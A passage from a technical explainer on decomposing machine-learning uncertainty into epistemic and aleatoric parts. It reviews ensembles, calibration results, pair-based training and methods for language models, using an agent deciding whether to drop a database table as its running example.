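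That is a serious limitation for an agent whose rare mistakes do great damage. Such an agent might search for more information only when the formula attributes most of its uncertainty to ignorance. With ten networks, it would then never search before an action with an average risk of 0.5%, even if the harm would destroy the company and a search would show whether the action was safe. It would need at least 200 networks for one of them to predict harm with certainty while the average stayed at 0.5%.

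Christensen and colleagues checked the geometry on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used ensembles and dropout sampling, with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters. The predictions stayed within the boundary. Larger networks were more confident, so more of their predictions lay near the origin. The epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding networks to an ensemble raised the share. Part of such a rise is statistical, because small ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average, and the researchers corrected for this.

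Although the epistemic share shrank as the networks grew, they became more accurate and better at detecting the hidden classes. The epistemic term can evidently still rank images by unfamiliarity when its size relative to the aleatoric term is misleading.

The boundary is only one reason the epistemic term shrinks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so much of the disagreement is averaged out inside each network before the formula is applied. Suppose ten groups of ten models each contain one model that predicts 100% and nine that predict 0%. Every group averages 10%. Applied only to these averages, the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty and attributes the entire 0.469 bits to chance. Kirsch demonstrated this loss of epistemic uncertainty in real ensembles of ensembles, and recovered some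 from larger vision models by splitting them into varied sub-models.

### Learning the two from separate sources

If the trouble comes from computing both uncertainty scores from the same predictions, one remedy is to compute them from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the final label. The paper's system has five varied predictors for each concept. The variance among the five is the epistemic score, and a separate output, trained on how much human annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric score.

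On a set of restaurant reviews, the epistemic score correlated with the model's errors at about 0.29, compared with 0.19 for a matched ensemble. The aleatoric score correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about a concept, while the best competing method reached 0.356. Removing the separately trained output lowered the new system's aleatoric correlation to 0.356 as well, but barely changed the epistemic result.

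The scores also identified different groups of reviews. The model was right 85.7% of the time when only the aleatoric score was high, but 56.6% of the time when only the epistemic score was high, a difference that a single uncertainty score would not have shown.

These results show that entanglement is avoidable when a separate training signal is available, but they are weaker evidence that the system has separated chance from missing information. The researchers trained the aleatoric output to predict annotator disagreement and then tested it on the same task, so a high correlation mainly shows that this disagreement is learnable. Annotators may also answer "unknown" about the noise level because the review never mentions it. That uncertainty comes from missing information, which the diner could supply in a sentence.

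The benefits also varied between datasets. On GoEmotions, where the task is to label the emotion in a text, the best correlations were only about 0.1 with errors and 0.2 with disagreement. Agents present a further difficulty because nobody routinely collects several independent judgements of what dropping a particular database table would do.

### Variance, distances and sets of probabilities

Other researchers still compute both numbers from a single source but change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to Wimmer and colleagues' criticism with measures computed separately for each label. One such measure is variance, where the variance between the models is again the epistemic part.

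Unlike the entropy measure, epistemic variance stays the same when all the beliefs shift by the same amount. It is 0.01 for an ensemble split between 0% and 20% and for one split between 40% and 60%. But it is still higher for the two-candidate agent than for the agent that knows nothing, at 0.25 against 0.083. Small ensembles also remain a problem. With two networks and an average risk of 0.5%, at most 0.5% of the total variance can be epistemic, an even smaller share than with entropy.

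Distance-based measures compare the learner's belief with the nearest belief that has no epistemic uncertainty, meaning one that puts all its probability on a single candidate. The distance can be the average amount the candidate probabilities would have to move, which is 50 percentage points for the two-candidate agent and 25 for the agent that knows nothing. As before, shifting a belief without changing its shape leaves the measure unchanged, but the two-candidate agent still gets the higher epistemic uncertainty, which is the order Wimmer and colleagues object to.

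A credal set represents the belief itself differently, as a set of probabilities that the learner considers possible, with no weights attached. The agent that knows nothing would give the risk of harm as "anywhere from 0% to 100%". It could then report its aleatoric uncertainty as somewhere between 0 and 1 bit, which would be a more honest report than 0.72 bits. Wimmer and colleagues see it as an advantage that a credal set can distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all the possibilities are equally likely.

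However, the set leaves out how plausible each probability is. Mukherjee and colleagues form their intervals from the lowest and highest predictions of the five predictors, so one outlying predictor can widen an interval as much as real disagreement among them. With these intervals, the two-candidate agent and the agent that knows nothing both report 0% to 100%, although a search could settle the matter for the first and perhaps not for the second. Wimmer and colleagues warn that such representations don't necessarily make uncertainty simpler to measure and split.

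No standard test settles which measure is best. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly compared the measures against lists of axioms, and mostly for classification. An agent can instead choose a measure based on the losses from its possible actions. But when every model lacks the same fact and they all agree, none of these measures detects that the fact is missing.

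## Can observed outcomes show which kind of uncertainty a model has?

A split between ignorance and chance is a claim about the world, but observed outcomes can neither confirm nor refute it if there is only one outcome per situation, however many situations there are. Two outcomes from the same situation are enough to start telling ignorance and chance apart.

### One toss per coin

Suppose you have two very large bags of coins. In the first, every coin is fair. In the second, half the coins are two-headed and half are two-tailed. You draw coins from one of the bags, toss each one once without first looking at its faces, and discard it. The probability of heads is 50% with either bag, but the uncertainty comes from chance with the fair coins and from ignorance with the trick coins, because looking at both faces of a trick coin would tell you how it will land.

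After a million tosses, each bag has produced about 500,000 heads in no particular order. No statistical test can show which record came from which bag, because any given sequence of heads and tails is as likely from one bag as from the other.

The same is true of every second-order distribution with the same mean. If Q describes how common each heads probability p is in the bag, then

P(heads) = average of p over Q

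and nothing else about Q affects a single toss. A bag in which every heads probability from 0% to 100% is equally common would produce the same kind of record too. In the database example, every second-order distribution with a mean of 10% fits a record of 1,000 deletions equally well.

More observed outcomes can't show whether a model's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, but other data can help. If an agent predicts better after searching the code than by always giving 10%, some of its uncertainty was epistemic. If it doesn't, the uncertainty could still be epistemic, because the agent may have searched the wrong part of the code.

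Single outcomes reveal little about which kind of uncertainty a model has, as a recent criterion illustrates. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, among all cases where it outputs the same second-order distribution, the outcome occurs as often as that distribution's mean implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because a model's 50% predictions could be right on average but still wrong whenever its distribution is wide.

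But suppose a model can distinguish the two bags and describes them the wrong way round. It outputs "exactly 50%" for the trick coins and "either 0% or 100%" for the fair ones. Half the coins in each group land heads, so the model passes. Hoarau proves that for any model that meets the criterion, the spread of its distribution carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

### Training losses that reward false certainty

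Some methods train a network to output a second-order distribution directly, using ordinary data with one label per example. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether minimizing these methods' losses produces distributions that faithfully represent the learner's uncertainty. They set two minimal requirements. As data accumulate, the learner's expected uncertainty must never rise and must fall at some point. With unlimited data, its distribution must concentrate on the true probability.

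They tested the losses on repeated tosses of a single coin, a problem that a Bayesian learner handles without difficulty. One type of loss averages an ordinary loss over probabilities drawn from the learner's distribution. With squared error or logarithmic loss, a learner always does at least as well by stating its average probability with complete certainty. After two heads in three tosses, it minimizes its loss by stating with complete certainty that the probability of heads is two thirds. The proof covers every ordinary loss for which stating the average scores at least as well as spreading belief across several probabilities.

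Another type adds a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that it fails when the penalty is too strong, assuming that the true probability is the unique best prediction and that small errors add little to the loss. They also prove that it fails when the penalty is too weak, assuming that spreading a prediction over several probabilities always scores strictly worse than predicting their average. Squared error and logarithmic loss meet all these assumptions, but the proofs may not cover penalties of intermediate strength.

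With logarithmic loss and a penalty strength of 1, a learner that has seen equal numbers of heads and tails ends up with a distribution whose standard deviation is 25 percentage points, whether it has seen four tosses or a million. A learner that knows nothing has a standard deviation of 29 points. A weaker fixed penalty gives a narrower distribution, but its width doesn't shrink with more tosses either. If the designer sets the strength to 1 divided by the number of tosses, the result is the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior. But the designer has then chosen how fast the uncertainty falls, which the learner was meant to learn by minimizing the loss.

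In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could work. A loss for ordinary predictions is "strictly proper" if forecasters can minimize their expected loss only by reporting their real probabilities. With a strictly proper second-order loss, they could do so only by reporting their real second-order distribution.

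No loss can always make honesty about both kinds of uncertainty the only best strategy if each report is scored against a single outcome. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it is either two-headed or two-tailed and considers each equally likely. Both assign heads a 50% probability, so they expect the same loss from any given report. If reporting that the chance of heads is "exactly 50%" were the only best report for the first person, it would also be the only best report for the second, who would have to lie. This argument applies to a loss of any shape.

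The 2023 paper also tries to rule out losses under which an honest report only ties for best, but this part of the argument needs assumptions. One case covers losses that change almost continuously with the report and, for each label, rank reports only by the average probability they give that label. The claim for this case seems too broad. With two labels, squared error applied to the average probability meets these conditions, and no report beats an honest one. But that loss ignores the spread, so it gives no reason to report the spread truthfully.

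The technical conditions in the other case imply, for two labels, that one report scores better than another whichever label occurs. Someone whose honest belief is the worse-scoring report then has a reason not to report it. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases don't cover every loss. They also prove a similar theorem for numerical outcomes.

They conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, because learning a second-order distribution from frequencies would require a sample of true probabilities, and people observe only outcomes.

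### Confidence intervals that never shrink

A statistical result in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) leads to a similar limit by a different argument. The paper considers intervals for the true probability of a yes/no outcome in a new situation. A 95% interval must contain that probability at least 95% of the time, averaged over new situations, whatever process generated the data.

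Barber proved that if no exact situation ever occurs twice, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. This is because, as with the two bags of coins, a process with real chance and a process whose outcomes were all settled in advance can produce identical data when nothing repeats, so the interval has to be valid for both. If the true risk of harm is 10% in every situation, the 95% intervals must be at least 75 percentage points wide on average, and more data doesn't lower that minimum.

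Requiring the interval to be valid for every process is very demanding. An analyst who assumes that similar situations have similar probabilities can get narrow intervals, but those intervals may be wrong if the assumption is false. The assumption would be false in the ignorance version of the database example, where two tables of the same age and type can have risks of 0% and 100%.

The limit disappears once enough situations repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) found that intervals can shrink toward zero only if the effective number of distinct situations is smaller than the square of the number of observations. With 1,000 observations spread over 10,000 equally common situations, about 50 pairs of observations will share a situation. With 100 million situations, there will almost certainly be no such pairs. The intervals can shrink even if most situations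 never appear in the data, because the matching pairs show how accurate the predictions are overall.

### Two tosses per coin

Now suppose you toss each coin twice before throwing it away. The fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time, two tails a quarter of the time, and a head and a tail half the time. The trick coins always give the same result twice.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. For each X-ray in a set, a model predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Either all the scans are ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they often disagree in the first case but never in the second.

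Two outcomes help because the probability of getting the same result twice depends on the spread of Q as well as its mean:

P(heads twice) = average of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

In the database example, suppose somebody could drop each of 1,000 tables, restore the whole system, and drop the table again. The expected counts are:

| Version | Harm both times | Harm once | No harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
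| Ignorance | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Chance | 10 | 180 | 810 |

If a table breaks something on one attempt but not on the other, chance is involved. If the chance version holds, the probability of seeing no such table among 30 is less than 0.3%. Rarer harms take more repeats to detect. At a risk of 0.5%, about 300 pairs of attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one pair with different outcomes.

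### Letting a model see one answer

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a way to train models. Its analogy is that a student who doesn't know the answer to a question can improve a guess by looking at somebody else's answer, while an expert gains nothing by looking.

The model trains on triples, each made up of a situation and two independent outcomes from it. It predicts one outcome from the situation alone, then predicts the other from the situation and the first outcome. In the ignorance version of the database example, the two outcomes always match, so the model learns to raise its prediction of harm from 10% to 100% when the first outcome is harmful. In the chance version, it learns to keep its prediction at 10%.

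After training, nobody has to supply a real outcome. To evaluate a possible outcome y, the model computes its probability p(y), and then its probability again as though y had already happened once, written p(y | y). Two quantities follow from these:

V = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

confidence ratio = p(y) / p(y | y)

V is the model's estimate of how much the true probability of y varies among the situations it can't distinguish. The table also includes the agent whose connection is either sound or fails one time in five, with both possibilities equally likely.

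| Case | Outcome | First prediction | After seeing it once | V | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | Heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed coin | Heads | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Table, chance version | Harm | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Table, ignorance version | Harm | 10% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Connection sound or faulty | Harm | 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.5 |

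V is 0.01 for the doubtful connection, the same variance that an ensemble would give if half its members predicted 0% and half predicted 20%. The ensemble's variance comes from disagreement among its members, while V comes from how often real outcomes repeat.

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, among the situations it treats alike, its stated probability equals the average true probability and its stated variance equals the variance of the true probabilities. Their central theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its predictions about pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Calibrated ways of predicting pairs correspond one to one with second-order calibrated sets of probabilities and variances.

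The theorem makes the problem much easier, because researchers already know how to train and test ordinary calibration. The training loss compares a predicted probability with an observed pair of outcomes, and the expected loss is lowest when the model reports its actual estimate for pairs. The impossibility results for second-order losses don't apply, because they concern losses computed from one outcome at a time. However, the model learns only the variances and covariances of the true probabilities of different outcomes, not the whole second-order distribution.

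A model can be second-order calibrated and still be uninformative. Even if it used none of the details of a table, it could be calibrated in this sense as long as it gave the right average risk and the right variance around it.

The two quantities also give guarantees for a model that is calibrated on pairs. If it predicts heads with a probability of 50% and a V of at most 0.0005 for a group of coins, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within 10 percentage points of 50%. The ratio limits the probability of what Johnson and colleagues call a statistical hallucination, a response that the real process would never produce. On average, that probability is at most 1 minus the ratio. In the ignorance version, the ratio for "no harm" is 0.9, so the limit is 10%, which is how often a service reads the table and makes "no harm" impossible.

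Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also gives a correction for yes/no outcomes that works with any model and a separate set of pairs. Code harm as 1 and no harm as 0, subtract the predicted probability from each of the two outcomes, and multiply the two errors together. Independent noise cancels in the average, which leaves the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. With a prediction of 10%, the averages are

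- Ignorance version: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- Chance version: 0.01 × 0.9² − 0.18 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1² = 0

Comparing this average with the model's estimates shows how much to scale the estimates up. The resulting intervals require no assumptions about the process that produced the outcomes. Barber's limit doesn't apply because each situation in the separate set has two outcomes. The guarantee holds only on average over situations, so an individual interval can still be wrong.

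### Ambiguous photographs

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. Here chance means disagreement among the labelers, and ignorance means the model hasn't learned how people see the picture.

The models learned from pairs of labels by two randomly chosen people. The competing methods received the same labels as separate examples. The researchers compared each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error on 5,000 held-out photographs. They could do this because each photograph had enough labels to give a good estimate of the true fractions. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The figures below are sums over the classes, averaged over eight training runs. An accurate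 method would have the same number in both columns of a pair.

| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

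The ensemble's disagreement stayed at 0.014 while its actual error almost tripled, because its members were making the same mistakes, which disagreement doesn't measure. The better of the two pair-trained models was as accurate as the ensemble, choosing the original label for 94.9% of the photographs. But on this small dataset, some pair-trained models produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a small penalty to discourage them.

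### Digits of π

In another experiment, a small language model was trained to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a randomly chosen true statement about the digit, which might, for example, give the digit, spell it, or say that it was even. Early digits came up more often in training than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others.

The probability of a sentence is a poor guide to whether such a model knows the digit, because even a correct sentence is only one of many possible answers. The ratio cancels much of this. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.094 for an answer spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These are close to the 0.1 and 0.5 we would expect from somebody guessing among ten digits. (Some other answers naming a digit had higher ratios, of up to 0.29.)

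The researchers drew 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false answers was generally slightly below the limit set by the ratio. Filtering by the ratio let the model give more answers at a lower error rate than filtering by sentence probability or by how often answers with the same meaning recurred. In rare cases the ratio was far above 1, sometimes 10,000 or more, usually because the first answer was garbled. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

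### The frozen lake

The third experiment involved actions in a task called "Frozen Lake", where an agent on a grid has to reach a goal. The agent can save time by crossing a lake, but one patch of the lake is unsafe, and its position changes between episodes. Johnson and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model to imitate experts who always knew where the patch was and avoided it. The model could see the patch only half the time.

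Simple imitation is dangerous here. Suppose there are two ways to cross a lake, left and right, and one of them is unsafe in each episode. The experts take the safe crossing 80% of the time and walk around the lake 20% of the time. A model that can't see which crossing is unsafe learns to go left 40% of the time, go right 40% of the time and walk around the lake 20% of the time. Its most likely routes are the two crossings, and each is unsafe half the time.

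The problem shows up in pairs of demonstrations from the same episode. If one expert went left, the left crossing must be safe, so the probability that another expert goes left rises from 40% to 80%. The ratio for going left is therefore 40%/80%, or 0.5. Seeing one expert walk around the lake reveals nothing about the patch, so the ratio for that route is 1.

The researchers allowed only paths whose ratio was within 0.05 of 1. When the patch was visible, the model took shortcuts across the lake as usual. When the patch was hidden, this rule rejected the paths across the lake and kept those around it, although the training data contained no examples of an expert making an unsafe crossing.

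The model in this test used its epistemic uncertainty to choose a safer action, as an agent should when it can't check. The experiment was a proof of concept in a small grid, and the model couldn't look for the patch. The method also needs experts who know the hidden fact, because a pair of demonstrations by people who were guessing would contain no information about it.

### Evidence from larger models

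These experiments date from 2024 and used small models. Johnson and colleagues expected the method to work for large models too, and suggested that collecting pairs for fine-tuning might be easier than changing a large model's design.

A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), measures what ensembles miss at larger scale. It divides language models' avoidable error into two parts. The "visible" part comes from disagreement between models, and averaging their predictions removes it. The "invisible" part is the avoidable error that remains in the averaged prediction. In the families of public models studied, making the models ten times larger reduced the visible part by about 24 to 37% and the invisible part by about 42 to 53%. Ensembles therefore capture a growing share of the avoidable error as models grow, but they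 still miss the errors their members have in common.

Even this measurement depends on an estimate of chance, because the data don't show chance directly. In ordinary text, almost every long passage has only one continuation, so we can't observe how well a perfect predictor would do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate a perfect predictor's performance and repeat their analysis over a range of plausible values.

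### More than two outcomes

Two outcomes per situation reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not the rest of their distribution. Suppose half of a company's connections never fail and half fail 20% of the time. At another company, 80% of the connections fail 5% of the time and 20% fail 30% of the time. Both have an average failure rate of 10% and a variance of 0.01, so pairs of attempts look the same at either company, even though only the first has connections that never fail. Three attempts on each connection begin to distinguish the companies, because all three fail 0.4% of the time at the first and 0.55% at the second.

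Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of outcomes, k. They call a model higher-order calibrated if its second-order distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities across all the situations where it makes that prediction. Since nobody can observe true probabilities, they also define a version that can be tested with outcomes. A model is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts the distribution of results in groups of k outcomes from the same situation. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and training on pairs corresponds to k = 2.

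Calibration with k outcomes gives the averages of p, p² and so on up to the kth power. As k grows, it approaches full higher-order calibration, with an error proportional to 1/√k. With two possible outcomes and k = 100 repeats, this error averages at most 5 percentage points of probability.

Higher-order calibration also gives the entropy formula a meaning it usually lacks. The aleatoric term then equals the true entropy of the outcomes, averaged over the situations that the model treats alike, and the epistemic term measures how far the true probabilities in those situations lie from their average. Ahdritz and colleagues assume nothing else about the process that generates the outcomes, whereas the usual Bayesian justification assumes that the model class contains the true process.

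The number of repeats required depends on the measure of uncertainty. Two are enough for a measure based on p × (1 − p), whose average depends only on the averages of p and p². Entropy requires more, because pairs of outcomes can't distinguish the two companies even though their average entropies differ (about 0.36 bits at the first and 0.41 bits at the second).

Training a model on groups of k outcomes can give it kth-order calibration, and so can adjusting it after training. To make the adjustment, Ahdritz and colleagues group the situations that receive similar predictions, collect k outcomes for a sample of situations in each group, and use the observed fractions as that group's second-order distribution. The amount of data needed can grow quickly with k and the number of possible outcomes. If order doesn't matter, two repeats with two possible outcomes can turn out in three ways, while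 ten repeats with ten possible outcomes can turn out in 92,378.

They tried the adjustment on CIFAR-10H, sorting the photographs into 100 groups by the model's top label and its confidence. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k increased, and increasing it beyond two helped substantially. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people could easily recognize but that were closely cropped or seen from an odd angle. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous, but one was a clear photograph of somebody holding a cat, which the labelers had disagreed about for no obvious reason.

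### Where an agent could get repeats

For software agents, a sandbox is a natural source of repeated outcomes. A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which mistakes do no damage. Developers can save its state, let the agent act, record the result, restore the saved state and run the same action again. If they do this in thousands of situations, they can train a world model on the pairs. The deployed agent can then compute V for a live action without performing it even once. (Asking a finished language model the same question twice doesn't produce such a pair, because both answers come from the model and not from the system it is predicting.)

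What the pairs measure depends on what the snapshot keeps fixed. Many programs get their random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the snapshot includes the seed that determines when the simulated connection fails, the connection will fail on both runs or on neither. Among 1,000 deletions in the chance version, about 100 will do harm on both runs and about 900 on neither, as in the ignorance version. A model trained on these pairs will give V as 0.09 instead of 0. An agent that relies on this estimate may waste time looking for a cause it can't find, because the live system will draw new random numbers.

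The opposite mistake is to restore too little. If the sandbox starts each run with a different selection of services, the first run may include one that reads the table and the second may not, which will make the agent's ignorance look like chance. Developers should restore every fact that the agent could find out before acting, and let everything else, including seeds and network delays, vary as it would in the live system.

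Repeated runs also reveal only what the sandbox contains. If the sandbox copies the database but not the services that use it, every deletion will be harmless on both runs. The pairs will correctly show no uncertainty in the sandbox, but the agent may still break a service when it acts on the real system.

Logs of past work may contain repeats too, since agents often retry failed commands. Suppose 10% of commands fail. If nearly every immediate retry also fails, most of the uncertainty about a new command comes from ignorance, because something lasting about the situation decides the result. If only 10% of retries fail, most of the uncertainty comes from chance. The comparison is fair only if the retried commands are typical of the failures and nothing relevant changed between attempts. If an agent retries only errors that look temporary, failures in general will seem more random than they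 are.

An irreversible action gives only one outcome to observe. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient, and regard this limitation as inherent in the problem. If an agent permanently deletes a table and a service breaks, the failure may have been certain from the start, or it may have had a one-in-ten chance of happening. Investigators can often find out which, but only from other evidence, such as the service's code. Before the deletion, the agent can use a model trained on repeated trials in reversible situations, provided the live system is similar enough to them. The single result of the deletion can't show whether the system was similar enough.

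## What could the formula mean for a single language model?

A deployed language model is one fixed set of weights, known as a checkpoint. If we put a single model into the entropy formula, the averaged prediction is just that model's own prediction. The total entropy then equals the average entropy, and the mutual information between outcome and model is zero. For a 10% risk of harm, the formula gives

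0.469 = 0.469 + 0

whatever the reason for the 10%. As Lin and colleagues point out, this labels all the uncertainty aleatoric, even when the model simply lacks a fact. Suppose you ask a model for the birthday of someone it has never read about, and it spreads its answer evenly over 365 days. The formula reports 8.5 bits of chance and no ignorance, although the person in question could tell you the date.

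This is the main reason for calling the decomposition ill-posed for language models. A defender could reply that the zero comes from a crude approximation. Bayes' theorem defines a posterior over all possible weights given the training data, and the models in that posterior might disagree about the birthday. But nobody can compute that posterior. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) state in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that mutual information with the weights has no tractable estimator for models of this size. Lin and colleagues add that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would change with the chosen model class.

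The zero applies only to the model's output probabilities. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers used a model's internal activations to separate inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. A single checkpoint may therefore contain some information about its epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy formula doesn't use it. Researchers have to vary something to get a nonzero second term from the formula, and they have tried several approaches.

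### Varying the weights

The approach closest to the original formula is to train several cheap variants of one model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner ones:

adapted weights = frozen weights + B × A

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats a set of such adapters as samples from the posterior. It averages their predictions and uses the mutual information between output and weights as the epistemic part. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) does the same for each token (a word or part of a word) the model generates.

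All the adapters share the same frozen base, so they can disagree only about what the extra training left open. If neither the base model nor the extra training data contain the birthday, every adapter may spread its probability over the whole year, and the formula will again attribute the uncertainty to chance. Christensen and colleagues found a further problem with small ensembles of classifiers. By their geometric analysis, an ensemble of five adapters attributes most of its uncertainty to chance whenever the average risk of harm is below about 7%.

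Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid extra training altogether. They estimate how much a prediction would move if the weights were slightly different:

1. Run the model and record p, the probability it gives to an answer.
2. Compute the gradient, which contains one number per weight for how quickly p changes as that weight changes.
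3. Assume that every weight is equally uncertain and that the errors in different weights are unrelated.

The variance of p across plausible weights is then proportional to the sum of the squared gradient entries, which gives the two estimates

epistemic ≈ sum of squared gradient entries

aleatoric ≈ p × (1 − p)

The usual alternative to the third step's equal-uncertainty assumption is to estimate the weights' uncertainty from training data, which outsiders rarely have for a language model. The paper shows that substitute data can distort the result. With a text classifier trained on four groups of topics, the researchers estimated the weights' uncertainty from one group at a time. Each estimate gave too little uncertainty on the group it came from. The ranking of test examples under the equal-uncertainty assumption was closer to the full-data ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.979, than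 the rankings from single groups were, at 0.920 to 0.962. A representative sample from all four groups distorted the comparison between topics less than the assumption did, so the case for the assumption depends on not having such a sample.

The assumption also doesn't specify how uncertain the weights are, so the epistemic number can be used to rank predictions but not to work out what share of the total uncertainty is ignorance. A yes/no prediction usually comes from a logistic function, in which case the gradient of p contains the factor p × (1 − p). The epistemic estimate contains the square of that factor, which is 0.0625 at a 50% prediction, 0.0081 at 10% and about 0.0001 at 1%. Other things equal, a model that is confident for no good reason therefore gets a low epistemic score.

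Grünefeld and colleagues used this approximation to study reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For each token in a trace, they computed the squared gradient and two aleatoric measures, p × (1 − p) and the entropy over all possible next tokens. They used how these three quantities changed along the trace to predict whether the final answer would be right.

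### Varying what the request means

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, leave the model alone and vary its input, which also works for models whose weights are secret. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might add that the country is the US.
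2. The model under study answers each clarified version several times, and answers with the same meaning are grouped together.
3. The answer distributions are averaged over the clarifications, and the entropy of the average is split in two.

The split looks almost exactly like the usual one:

entropy of the averaged answer = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy under each clarification

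But Hou and colleagues swap the usual labels. They call the mutual information aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the request, which training would not remove. They treat the average entropy as epistemic because the clarified questions are supposed to have clear answers. They acknowledge the swap and that their epistemic term departs from the traditional definition.

The swap requires ambiguity to be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The paper states this as an assumption, but it is false in the chance version of the database example. Every clarification of the request leaves the risk at 10%, so the method finds no aleatoric uncertainty and reports all 0.469 bits as epistemic.

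### One request, split both ways

Suppose a user tells the agent to "drop the old customer table", and two tables fit that description, customers_old and customers_2019. The agent thinks the user is equally likely to mean either. Its model has two adapters, which predict these probabilities of harm:

| | User means customers_old | User means customers_2019 | Request as written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
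| Adapter A | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Adapter B | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Average | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The last column averages the two readings. The overall risk is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

If we vary the adapters, we compare 40% with 60%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.971 bits, which leaves 0.029 bits of disagreement. If we vary the clarifications, we compare 10% with 90%. Each has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits of disagreement. With the labels that go with each method, the results are:

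| What we vary | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| Clarifications | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The agent should ask the user which table they mean, because the answer would remove an average of 0.531 bits of uncertainty, the amount in the second row. An agent that used only the first row would conclude that there is almost nothing to learn. Hou and colleagues recommend asking for a more concrete request when their aleatoric term is high, so a designer can use that term to choose the right action if they know that "aleatoric" here refers to uncertainty the agent should ask the user about.

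We can also vary the adapter and the clarification together. The four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.361 bits, so the adapters and the clarifications together account for 0.639 bits. The split between them depends on which we reveal first. If we reveal the user's meaning first, it accounts for 0.531 bits and the adapter for another 0.108. If we reveal the adapter first, it accounts for 0.029 bits and the user's meaning for another 0.610.

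The remaining 0.361 bits may not come from chance either. If harm depends only on whether a service reads the table, as in the ignorance version, a good enough search would remove them too.

### Varying the examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) vary those examples in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*. Their tasks include labeling the emotion in a sentence as sadness, joy, love or anger. A prompt whose examples don't cover all the labels can easily mislead the model.

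They choose several sets of examples and generate several responses with each set. From each response they take only the probabilities of the possible labels, and combine these into one distribution per set of examples. They then compute

epistemic = average entropy of these distributions

aleatoric = entropy of their average − epistemic

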